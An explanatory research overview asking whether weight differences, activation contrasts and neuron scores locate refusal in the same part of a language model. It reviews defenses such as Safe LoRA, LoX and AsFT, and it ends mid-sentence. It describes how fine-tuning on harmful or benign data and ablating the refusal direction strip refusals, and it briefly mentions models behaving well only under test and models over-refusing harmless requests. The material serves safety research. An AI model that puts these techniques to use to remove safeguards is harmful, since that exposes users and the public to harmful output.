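# Do weight-based and activation-based methods locate safety in the same place in a language model?

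## What does it mean to locate safety inside a language model?

Companies that release a language model as an assistant usually train it to refuse harmful requests, such as how to rob a bank. Researchers have used three approaches to look for the parts of the model that produce these refusals. Some compare the model's parameters before and after safety training. Others compare its internal state on harmful prompts with its state on harmless ones. A third group scores individual neurons or parameters by how much safe answers depend on them. Much of the interest is practical, because someone who knew which parts produce refusal could try to keep them intact while adapting the model to a new task.

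### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A small chat model has several billion of them, and they stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights and a particular prompt. A disposition to refuse must be stored in the weights, since nothing else in the model carries over from one conversation to the next, but it shows only in the activations, when the model processes a request.

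Most language models are transformers, stacks of layers that each hold an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token position, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this stream as a communication channel: every layer reads from it through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

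$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has made its addition. Attention carries information from one token position to another, so that the last position can reflect the whole request. The MLP works on each position separately. At any depth, then, the stream is the token's starting vector plus everything the modules have added since. The modules themselves do not respond linearly, so a vector that a researcher adds by hand at layer 10 can have effects at layer 20 that no simple sum predicts.

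The stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that it has no preferred coordinates, because one could rotate it, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behavior. So researchers look for directions in the stream and don't attach meaning to its individual coordinates.

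Neurons are another matter, because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each of them separately. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), a search for the neurons behind safe answers, uses the formula

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}^{\top}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

The gate and up matrices turn the stream vector $x$ into a longer list of numbers, one per neuron. The down matrix then multiplies each number by that neuron's write vector and adds the results to the stream. One MLP layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron more broadly, as a row or column of any of several weight matrices. Under either definition, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so a neuron dedicated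 to refusal is unlikely.

### Base models, aligned models and refusal

Developers first train a base model to continue text, then post-train it into an assistant, called the aligned model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents both phases for an open family of models. The first stage of base model training alone used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The Instruct version then went through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning.

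Alignment training makes a model's answers much safer. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, gave the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench test set. An AI judge found 39.0% of the base model's answers unsafe, compared with 3.9% for the finished Instruct model. The rate was lowest, at 3.0%, right after supervised fine-tuning, and preference tuning raised it again. Base models also sometimes refuse requests without this training. *MLLMEraser* (2025) shows an example from the base version of Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that handles text and images. Some of what produces refusal may therefore predate alignment, and a method that looks only at what alignment changed would miss it.

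Nearly all of this research measures safety as refusal. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) gives the common definition of refusal, which is intentional noncompliance because of safety constraints, policy violations or an unsuitable context, and argues that the usual benchmarks rely on vague notions of harm. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) uses two scores, because an answer can lack a stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" and still be harmless. One score checks for those phrases, and the other comes from a separate model that checks whether the answer contains harmful content.

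Measuring refusal misses a good deal of safety. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 fully answered a neutrally worded question about igniting pyrotechnic material but refused a more suspicious wording that asked for the same information. OpenAI has since trained GPT-5 on the safety of its output, with a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so a careful partial answer can earn as much as a refusal. A search for the source of refusal in such a model would find only part of what keeps its answers safe.

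Refusing a request can also be a mistake. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) treats both harmful compliance and the rejection of harmless prompts that merely sound risky as errors. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), which studies conversations about suicidal thoughts, distinguishes refusing harmful assistance from refusing to engage with a person who seeks help. A model that behaves well only under test conditions would also pass every refusal benchmark. Researchers still use refusal as a measure of safety because it is frequent, easy to elicit and easy to score.

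### Fine-tuning, LoRA and the loss of refusal

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data, for instance a company's support conversations. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original matrix $W_0$ frozen and learns a small addition to it:

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

Suppose $W_0$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the rank $r$, the inner width of the two small matrices, is 16. Then $B$ is 4,096 × 16 and $A$ is 16 × 4,096, so together they have about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. $B$ starts at zero, so $BA$ initially adds nothing to $W_0$. Throughout training, $BA$ can write to at most 16 independent directions. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was enough on GPT-3, whose stream is 12,288 wide.

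Further training can weaken refusal even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that received an answer with the worst harmfulness score rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, needed only 100 benign examples to raise failure rates to as high as 85.7% in models that had almost never given unsafe answers.

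Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test, in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight chat models on benign data in 138 runs, and compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of the resulting models. Training on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models, while training on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, weakened it in only one model. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a defense, reports substantial losses after LoRA training on GSM8K, including in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where Cao and colleagues saw almost none. The training recipe presumably matters as much as the data.

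### Directions, subspaces and singular values

A direction is a vector whose length one ignores. A subspace is everything one can reach by adding up multiples of a few directions: a line for one direction, a plane for two. To say which directions a weight change mainly writes to, researchers use singular value decomposition. Here is a weight change small enough to check by hand:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -0.8 \\ 4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

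The matrix maps the input (1, 0) to (3, 4), which has length 5, and the input (0, 1) to (−0.8, 0.6), which has length 1 and is perpendicular to (3, 4). Singular value decomposition finds such pairs for any matrix, including the usual case where the inputs do not lie along the axes. The perpendicular input directions are the right singular vectors, the perpendicular output directions are the left singular vectors, and the stretch factors, 5 and 1 in the example, are the singular values. The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the matrix's squared entries, 26, so the first direction accounts for 25/26 of this change, or 96%. Keeping only the first left singular vector, $u$ = (0.6, 0.8), therefore reduces the matrix to one output direction and loses little.

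Projection splits any vector into a part inside a subspace and a remainder at right angles to it. For example, the vector (2, 1) has a dot product of 2 with the unit vector $u$ = (0.6, 0.8), so the part along $u$ is (1.2, 1.6) and the remainder is (0.8, −0.6). Their squared lengths are 4 and 1, so 80% of the vector's squared length lies along $u$. That share is unremarkable in two dimensions, where a random vector averages 50%, but it would be striking in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, where the average is 1/4,096.

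*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) does the same with many directions at once. The top $k$ left singular vectors form the columns of a matrix $U_k$. Multiplying an update by $P_k = U_kU_k^{\top}$ keeps the part inside the subspace these vectors span, and multiplying by $I - P_k$ removes that part.

### Three estimates from one model

Suppose three researchers want to locate safety in a chat model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. The first works from weights, so she never needs to run the request for help with a bank robbery. She subtracts the base model's matrices from the aligned model's and decomposes each difference to get a handful of directions per matrix. The second works from activations. He runs the robbery request along with many other harmful and harmless ones, records the residual stream at, say, layer 15 just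 before the answer begins, and subtracts the harmless average from the harmful average. The result is a single vector of 4,096 numbers, called the refusal direction. The third works with neurons. She also runs the request, but she measures how much the model's internal state would change without each neuron and lists the neurons with the highest scores. Each may say that she or he has found where safety is located, though the first has a set of subspaces, the second a vector, and the third a list of neurons.

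### Four meanings of "located"

Researchers who say safety is located in part of a model may mean that training changed that part. Subtracting the weights before training from the weights after training shows only where the weights changed. Olmo 3's post-training also taught the Instruct model to call software functions and keep its answers short, so the weight difference includes those changes along with the ones that produce refusals.

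They can also mean that the place carries information about harm. The usual test is a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations and sorts harmful from harmless requests. Cao and colleagues fitted linear probes on each aligned model, froze them, and applied them to all the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes still detected harm in every version, scoring a harmful request above a harmless one at least 99.87% of the time, even in a version that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, the gap between the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests fell to a median 38% of its original size in versions where refusal had weakened, and to 87% where it had held. The gap at this second position follows refusal closely, but Cao and colleagues make no causal claim for either position.

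Showing that a place in the model causes refusal requires an intervention. Guo and colleagues ran an aligned model and its fine-tuned copy on the same harmful prompt, moved the residual-stream vector from one into the other at a chosen layer, and checked whether typical refusal words or typical compliance words scored higher. The final layer had the strongest effect. But the model computes its next word directly from the final state, so a swap there is bound to work and shows little about where the decision forms. A successful intervention also doesn't show that the place is the only one that can cause refusal. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that steers a model toward or away from refusing may be one of several structures that can do so.

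A developer wants to know whether protecting a location in the model will preserve refusal during later training. Evidence that the location causally affects refusal does not establish this. Barez and colleagues warn that even a mechanism supported by good causal evidence may not give reliable control, partly because other components can compensate when one changes. Fine-tuning that leaves a protected direction untouched could still weaken refusal by changing the layers that read from it.

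### Why agreement matters

Li and colleagues set three requirements for a "safety region" of a model's parameters. Changing it should change safety behavior, constraining it should leave other abilities unaffected, and different sets of harmful prompts should lead to the same region, because a real region is a property of the model and not of the data used to find it. By the same reasoning, if refusal has a definite location, weight differences, activation contrasts and neuron scores should all identify it, at least once their results are translated into common terms.

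Defenses already depend on locating safety. Some restrict fine-tuning updates using a subspace taken from weight differences, some hold refusal-related activations steady, and some freeze high-scoring neurons. Each protects the location found by one method and assumes the other methods would find the same place. If they would, a developer can use whichever method takes the least compute. Otherwise, fine-tuning may leave the protected part intact but weaken refusal by changing other parts of the model. Even if all three methods agree, they may have found directions that matter for nearly anything the model does, not just safety. Ponkshe and colleagues suspect this of the directions they took from weight differences.

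## How is safety located from the change in a model's weights?

The weight-based method needs two versions of a model, one from before alignment training and one from after. For example, Meta published both Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, so anyone can subtract one model's weights from the other's. The method assumes the largest parts of the difference are the ones that make the model refuse.

### From two sets of weights to a subspace

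The subtraction goes matrix by matrix. For each matrix, the result is the alignment update:

$$\Delta_A = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The sum on the right is the singular value decomposition, with terms ordered from largest to smallest singular value. Each right singular vector $v_i$ is an input direction that the update responds to, and the matching left singular vector $u_i$ is the output direction it produces.

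The researcher keeps the $k$ strongest terms and uses their left singular vectors to build a projector, $P_k = U_kU_k^{\top}$, which can limit what a later update adds to the layer's output. The right singular vectors give a second projector, $V_kV_k^{\top}$. Multiplying the update by it from the other side keeps the part that responds to the same inputs. Most methods use only the left projector. *CSULoRA* (2026) uses both to divide a LoRA update into four blocks, according to whether each block's input and output directions lie inside or outside the alignment subspace.

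Where these directions lie depends on the matrix. An MLP's down matrix and an attention module's output matrix write to the residual stream, so their left singular vectors are directions in the stream and can be compared directly with a refusal direction. Attention's query, key and value matrices and the MLP's gate and up matrices read from the stream but write to spaces inside their modules, so only their right singular vectors lie in the stream.

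There is no agreed rule for choosing $k$. Ponkshe and colleagues tried values from 1% to 99% of the possible number of directions. *CSULoRA* keeps enough directions to account for 95% of the sum of the squared singular values. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) added only the top $k$ terms of each alignment update to the base model. They chose the smallest $k$ for which the resulting model's attack success rate, the share of harmful requests it fulfills, was within one percentage point of the aligned model's.

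In a version of Llama-2-7B that the researchers had aligned themselves on 65,600 preference examples, the number needed was six directions per matrix, out of up to 4,096 independent ones. This is good evidence that a few directions per matrix can be enough to produce refusals. The same six directions may also affect other behavior. The attack tests used 100 openly harmful requests from AdvBench, so subtler requests might need more directions.

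### Separating safety from the rest of alignment

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) point out in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* that the usual alignment methods train for helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the resulting change in weights contains both, along with instruction following and style.

Ponkshe and colleagues therefore also constructed a narrower update. They trained base models on the entries labeled safe in BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers with safety labels, and subtracted the base weights from the trained weights. This safety-tuning update omits most of what a developer's post-training teaches, but it can't isolate safety completely, because a base model trained on safe answers also learns to answer questions. Ponkshe and colleagues built both updates to test whether either is specific to safety.

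Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a copy of an aligned model on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, then subtracted the copy's weights from the original's. Both versions are helpful, so helpfulness should mostly cancel, leaving what they call a safety vector. The procedure needs little data because destroying refusal takes far fewer examples than creating it. *LSSF* (2026) starts from the same kind of difference but treats it as a mixture of low-rank drift away from safety and general damage to the model's abilities. It extracts the low-rank part and uses only that.

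The number of directions in a narrow update can be an artifact of the training method. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that in safety-only LoRA training at ranks from 4 to 20, the number of non-negligible singular values always equaled the rank. A rank-8 LoRA update can have at most eight nonzero singular values, so the result shows that training used every available direction, but not how many directions are necessary for safety.

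### Safe LoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, turned the alignment update into a defense that later methods still use as a baseline. Suppose a company has fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA. Safe LoRA needs no further training and no data. For each matrix that has a LoRA update $\Delta W$, it computes the alignment update, which Hsu and colleagues call the alignment matrix $V$, and from it a projector:

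$$\hat{C} = V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}$$

Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $\hat{C}$ keeps the part that writes to directions $V$ can also write to. The formula does not restrict the projection to the top $k$ directions, so if $V$ is square and invertible, it can write to every direction, $\hat{C}$ is the identity matrix, and the projection changes nothing. Hsu and colleagues adapted the query and value matrices in Llama-2-7B, which are square. Yet in their test the harmfulness score, GPT-4's rating of answers from 1 (safe) to 5, was 1.18 with the exact projector and 4.66 without a defense. The computed projector must have differed from the identity, perhaps because $V$ was nearly singular and rounding errors distorted the inverse.

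Hsu and colleagues also offered a faster version, which took 0.0086 seconds to compute instead of 2.17 and did slightly better on safety and on general ability:

$$C = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V\rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert V\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. $C$ multiplies an update's component along $u_i$ by $\sigma_i^2/\lVert V\rVert_F$, so it favors the strongest directions and is not a true projector. For a matrix with singular values 5 and 1, like the earlier example, the factors are about 4.9 and 0.2, while a projector onto the top direction would have factors of 1 and 0. The factors also depend on the size of $V$, so doubling $V$ would double them without changing the directions.

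Projecting every matrix can erase what the model learned about the fine-tuning task. Safe LoRA therefore computes the cosine similarity between $\Delta W$ and $C\Delta W$, treating each matrix as one long vector, and replaces $\Delta W$ with $C\Delta W$ only where the cosine is below a threshold $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.35$, it replaced the changes to 7 of the 64 adapted matrices in a Llama-2 model that had learned to summarize dialogues. In Llama-3, a good balance between safety and task performance required projecting about 35% of the adapted matrices, which Hsu and colleagues attribute to Llama-3's weaker alignment.

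The table gives their attack success rates. The task score is a 1-to-10 rating of general ability (MT-Bench) in the first two rows and a measure of word overlap with reference summaries in the others.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After Safe LoRA | Task score, LoRA → Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 harmful examples | 3.0% | 95.8% | 3.0% | 4.54 → 6.34 |
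| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca (benign) | 3.0% | 86.7% | 6.7% | 5.06 → 5.62 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Summaries and 100 harmful examples | 3.0% | 45.5% | 8.8% | 50.7% → 49.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Summaries and 100 harmful examples | 6.4% | 20.6% | 10.3% | 49.4% → 49.0% |
| Gemma | Summaries and 100 harmful examples | 2.1% | 93.3% | 32.4% | 50.0% → 46.5% |

Hsu and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, which overstates the harm. After Alpaca training, 86.7% of attacks succeeded by this count, but the average harmfulness score was only 2.25.

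The first row is weak evidence that the alignment subspace holds safety, even though it looks like the most impressive result. Safe LoRA projected every adapted matrix there, and the outcome was almost exactly the original chat model, with a general ability score of 6.34 against 6.31 and a harmfulness score of 1.055 against 1.058. Shrinking the fine-tuning update to almost nothing would have produced the same numbers. The summarization results are more informative because Llama-2 kept nearly all of its improvement on the task, from 34% before fine-tuning to 49.8%. However, Safe LoRA left most of that model's adapted matrices unchanged, so the improvement could have come from those matrices.

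*Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025) uses the same base-versus-chat projector to estimate how far each layer has departed from alignment. It measures the distance between the layer's LoRA update and the projected version of that update, then uses this distance to guide pruning.

### Adding the safety vector back

Bhardwaj and colleagues make no attempt to filter the fine-tuning update. They add their safety vector to the fine-tuned weights, entry by entry and without any decomposition:

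$$\theta_{\text{restored}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + \gamma\,(\theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{harm-tuned}})$$

They set $\gamma$ to 0.5 and tested the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on five benign datasets, which covered instructions in three languages, code and math. GPT-4 judged the answers to 550 harmful questions. After LoRA fine-tuning, an average of 33.6% of answers were unsafe, and adding the vector reduced this to 13.2%. After full fine-tuning, adding the vector reduced the share from 22.2% to 4.7%, close to the original model's 2.2%. The average loss in task performance was 2.4% with LoRA and 0.5% with full fine-tuning.

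The harm-tuned copy had trained on 100 questions from that same test set, so the results on other tests matter more. On a benchmark whose topics do not overlap with the first one, the vector reduced unsafe answers after LoRA fine-tuning from 18.2% to 5.9%. It also reduced the rate in Vietnamese from 53.6% to 27.4%, although the harmful training data were in English. The vector evidently contains something more general than refusals of those 100 questions, though all these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model.

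### Strengthening the update before fine-tuning

Perin and colleagues' method, low-rank extrapolation (LoX), changes the aligned model before anyone fine-tunes it:

$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta_A + \alpha P_k\Delta_A$$

With $k = 6$ and $\alpha = 1.25$, LoX scales the top six directions of each update to 2.25 times the strength that alignment gave them. Fine-tuning on Dolly, a benign instruction dataset, then raised the attack success rate to 7%, compared with 52% without LoX. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the rate was 9% with LoX and 63% without it. Extrapolating along all directions made the model produce nonsense sooner than extrapolating along a few, which suggests that the weaker directions are mostly noise for this purpose.

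The method worked less well on other models. For a Llama-2 model aligned on only 22,500 examples, LoX raised the success rate of one attack, which trains the model to adopt an obedient new identity, from 69.3% to 81.3%. With Mistral-7B aligned on 65,600 examples, Perin and colleagues had to reduce $\alpha$ to 0.5 to avoid nonsensical output, and LoX lowered the attack success rate after Alpaca training only slightly, from 69% to 66%.

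Perin and colleagues also propose that fine-tuning weakens refusal by counteracting the top directions of the alignment update. They measured the share of the total weight change since the base model that lies in those directions. The share fell in all four Llama-2 models fine-tuned on math problems, and safety degraded most where the share fell most. But the share can fall even when fine-tuning leaves the top directions alone, because any change in other directions increases the total. The correlation therefore does not establish that fine-tuning undoes the part of the update that produces refusal.

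### Anchoring training to the update

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, intervene during fine-tuning. They add a penalty to the training loss for the part of the update that falls outside the alignment direction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert (I - C_{\text{aligned}})\,\Delta W\rVert^2$$

AsFT's $C_{\text{aligned}}$ has the same formula as Safe LoRA's exact projector. The two methods were compared on four chat models fine-tuned to classify news articles, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 43.1% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning, 12.2% with Safe LoRA and 7.6% with AsFT. AsFT's average accuracy on the classification task was 87.8%, three percentage points above Safe LoRA's.

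Yang and colleagues found that Llama-2's weights could move about 13 times as far along the alignment direction as along a direction learned from harmful data before safety failed. In Gemma-2, they could move about 67 times as far. Harmful updates to Llama-2-7B had an average cosine of 0.0006 with the alignment direction. Yang and colleagues concluded that harm lies mainly in the directions perpendicular to alignment, which is their justification for the penalty.

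That conclusion goes further than the measurements support. In a space with millions of dimensions, nearly all directions, including those of harmless updates, are almost perpendicular to any given direction. Yang and colleagues start from an earlier finding that moderate changes in random directions leave safety intact, and those directions are also nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction. They also found that penalizing movement along the alignment direction does not reduce harm. But if an update has almost no component in that direction, such a penalty has little effect on it, while AsFT's penalty applies to nearly the whole update. AsFT may therefore work partly because it keeps the update small.

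If harmful fine-tuning worked by reversing alignment, the cosine would be clearly negative rather than near zero. The near-zero value also suggests that weight-based estimates may disagree with each other. Bhardwaj and colleagues' safety vector is a harmful update with its sign flipped, so it could be nearly perpendicular to the alignment update, even though both are supposed to represent safety. However, Hsu and colleagues found that Safe LoRA worked about equally well when they replaced the base model with a harm-tuned copy.

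Both results can be right. Two updates may write to the same directions in response to different inputs. The cosine between them would then be zero, even though their left singular vectors span the same subspace. Safe LoRA may also work with either matrix only because it shrinks the fine-tuning update. Comparing the two subspaces directly would help test these explanations.

Work from 2026 treats the subspace more cautiously. *CSULoRA* shrinks each block of a LoRA update by an amount that depends on how much of the update the block contains, whereas Safe LoRA either projects a matrix fully or leaves it alone. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* gives a theoretical reason for caution by proving that, under certain conditions, fine-tuning degrades alignment even when its first steps are almost perpendicular to the safety-sensitive directions.

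### What a weight difference leaves out

Singular values rank directions by how much the weights changed, but the effect of a change depends on the inputs that reach it. In the example matrix from earlier, the top direction accounts for 96% of the squared change. But if harmful prompts produce the input (0.1, 2), which lies almost entirely along the weaker reading direction, the output has a component of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 along the top direction and 1 × 2 = 2 along the other one. The direction with 4% of the squared weight change then produces 94% of the squared effect on these prompts, and a researcher who kept only the top direction would discard it.

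Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, build their subspace from inputs for this reason. They run harmful prompts that the aligned model refuses, collect the inputs $X$ to a layer's MLP output matrix, and look for updates that satisfy $\Delta W X \approx 0$. An update of this kind can be large and still leave the layer's response to those prompts nearly unchanged. Even this does not protect the layer's output fully, because earlier layers may change and send it different inputs. To a first approximation, and leaving aside the layer's nonlinear function, the change in its output is

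$$\Delta y \approx W_0\,\Delta h + \Delta W\,h_0$$

where $h_0$ is the original input and $\Delta h$ is the change in it. Subtracting one layer's weights captures $\Delta W$ but gives no information about $h_0$ or $\Delta h$.

*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) also uses activations to choose directions. The method records a layer's inputs on harmful prompts with safe refusals, rewrites the layer's weights in terms of the main directions of those inputs, and freezes the 10% of coefficients that matter most for safe answers. After fine-tuning, the model scored 14.7 on a set of attacks, where lower is safer, compared with 34.0 when 10% of the original parameters were frozen instead. The comparison is with individual parameters, so it doesn't show how well the singular vectors of an alignment update would have done.

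Subtracting the weights before alignment from those after it also removes anything the model had already learned. If the model learned to represent harm during pretraining, and alignment only connected that representation to refusal, the difference contains only the connection.

An experiment on a different behavior shows that such a case can occur. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies models that become broadly misaligned after training on narrow data. The relevant subspace existed before that training, and injecting it into the original model's activations was enough to cause misalignment. Removing it from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Removing the relevant subspace from the weight gradients, which determine how training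 changes the weights, had no effect.

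## How is safety located from a model's activations?

A model's activations depend on everything the model learned in training, including what it learned before alignment. Most activation-based methods need only the aligned model, because they compare its activations on harmful and harmless requests.

### The difference in means

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* finds this direction by plain averaging. At layer $\ell$ and token position $i$, the refusal direction is

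$$r_i^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t\in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(\ell)}(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t\in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(\ell)}(t)$$

where $x_i^{(\ell)}(t)$ is the stream vector at that layer and position when the model reads prompt $t$. Each average covers 128 prompts. Averaging mostly cancels what is peculiar to single prompts and keeps whatever the groups consistently differ in, which need not be refusal alone. One of the harmful prompts requests a virus that destroys data, and one of the harmless prompts requests a memorial day speech, so the groups also differ in subject and tone.

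Chat models read each request inside a template, a set of fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The researchers took the vectors from the template tokens after the request. These tokens are the same for every prompt, so any difference between their vectors must come from what attention carried over from the request. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidate directions.

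The researchers used another 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts to choose among the candidate directions. They selected the direction whose removal most reduced the probability of refusal on harmful prompts, provided that adding it made refusal likely on harmless prompts and removing it barely changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only represent the words that begin a refusal. The best layer ranged from layer 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B to layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B.

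### Removing and adding the direction

A removal test checks whether refusal depends on the direction. While the model runs, the researchers subtract the component along the direction from the stream vector at every layer and position. They ran the test on 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and refusals of harmful requests fell in every model family. In Llama-3 8B Instruct, the share of answers with a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate model judged safe fell from 97% to 15%.

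To test whether the direction is enough to produce a refusal, the researchers added the vector at its original layer while the models read 100 harmless instructions. The models began to refuse these too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

After the direction was removed, Llama-3 8B could still repeat a refusal sentence when a user asked for one, so the direction does more than control particular words. Scores on most tests of general ability fell by less than 1% on average. But all 13 models scored 1.0 to 5.9 points lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. This may be because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

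Removing the direction also worked less well when Llama-2 7B had its default system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation and tells the model to avoid harmful content. After removal, the model gave harmful answers to 22.6% of requests with this prompt and 79.9% without it. Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to more than 70% of requests with or without a system prompt, even when the prompt was Llama-2's. Llama-2 evidently has some way of producing safe answers that doesn't depend on this one direction.

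Removing a direction at only one layer can have a weaker effect than removing it at every layer, because later layers may write it back into the residual stream. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), removing a harm direction at one layer reduced the refusal rate from about 94% to about 60%.

The refusal direction seems to exist before alignment training. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* took the directions found in four chat models and measured how strongly the matching base models expressed them. The base models' activations had a high cosine similarity with the direction on harmful prompts and a low one on harmless prompts, much as in the chat models. Comparing base and chat weights could therefore miss much of this representation. The paper presents its main result as an existence proof and leaves open whether the direction represents harm, danger,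 or nothing that a person could easily name.

### Probes and principal components

A linear probe is another way to get a direction. It learns a vector $w$ and an offset $b$ such that

$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w\cdot x + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The direction is $w$ scaled to length one.

A probe and a difference in means can give different directions on the same data. Suppose the averages for harmful and harmless prompts differ by 2 on a horizontal axis and by 1 on a vertical axis, so the difference in means is (2, 1). Within each group, the variance is 4 horizontally and 0.25 vertically. If the activations are normally distributed and the axes uncorrelated, the best linear classifier divides each gap by the variance on that axis, which gives (0.5, 4). This direction relies mostly on the vertical axis, where the groups overlap less. Both directions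 separate the groups, but the cosine between them is only 0.55. A probe finds the feature that sorts the prompts most reliably, and the model's refusals need not depend on the same feature.

Researchers can also pair each harmful prompt with a matched harmless one. They subtract the harmless prompt's activation from the harmful prompt's and take the first principal component of these differences, the direction along which they are largest. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, but here the average is the difference in means. Subtracting it would leave components that describe how the pairs vary and could miss what they have in common. Researchers can avoid this problem by skipping the subtraction or by flipping the sign of a random half of the differences.

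### Choosing a layer without refusal words

The original selection procedure estimates refusal from the probability of typical first words. For Llama-3, this was the single token "I", which can also begin an answer such as "I can do that". Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, choose the layer and position from activations alone. They compute a difference in means at every layer for the last five template tokens. Then they find the 10% of layers where activations on harmful and harmless prompts are least alike, and score each candidate by its effect there:

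$$S = \cos(\bar a_{+},\, \bar b) + \cos(\bar a,\, \bar b_{-})$$

Here $\bar a$ is the mean activation on harmless prompts and $\bar b$ is the mean on harmful ones. The plus sign means that they added the candidate, and the minus sign means that they removed it. A high score means that adding the candidate makes harmless prompts resemble harmful ones inside the model, and that removing it makes harmful prompts resemble harmless ones.

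COSMIC, the method of Siu and colleagues, controlled refusal about as well as the older selection procedure on eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. It also found usable directions in weakly aligned models and in models manipulated into refusing everything, where refusal words carry no information. But COSMIC picks from the same kind of candidates, differences in means, so its success isn't evidence that a different kind of estimate would lead to the same place.

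### Is there only one refusal direction?

A direction can pass the removal test without being the only refusal direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for others. They started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent until adding it made refusal steadily more likely and removing it ended refusals of harmful requests without altering answers to harmless ones.

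In Llama-3 8B, removing the direction they found led to harmful answers on 80.3% of test requests, compared with 79.7% for the difference in means. Removing their direction lowered the model's TruthfulQA score by 1.8 points, while removing the difference in means lowered it by 4.1, so the difference in means evidently includes something besides refusal. Averaging also came close to failing in Qwen 2.5 7B, where only one of the candidates from all layers and token positions could induce refusal and had acceptably small side effects.

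Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of refusal directions. Starting from $N$ directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ at right angles to one another, they defined a cone:

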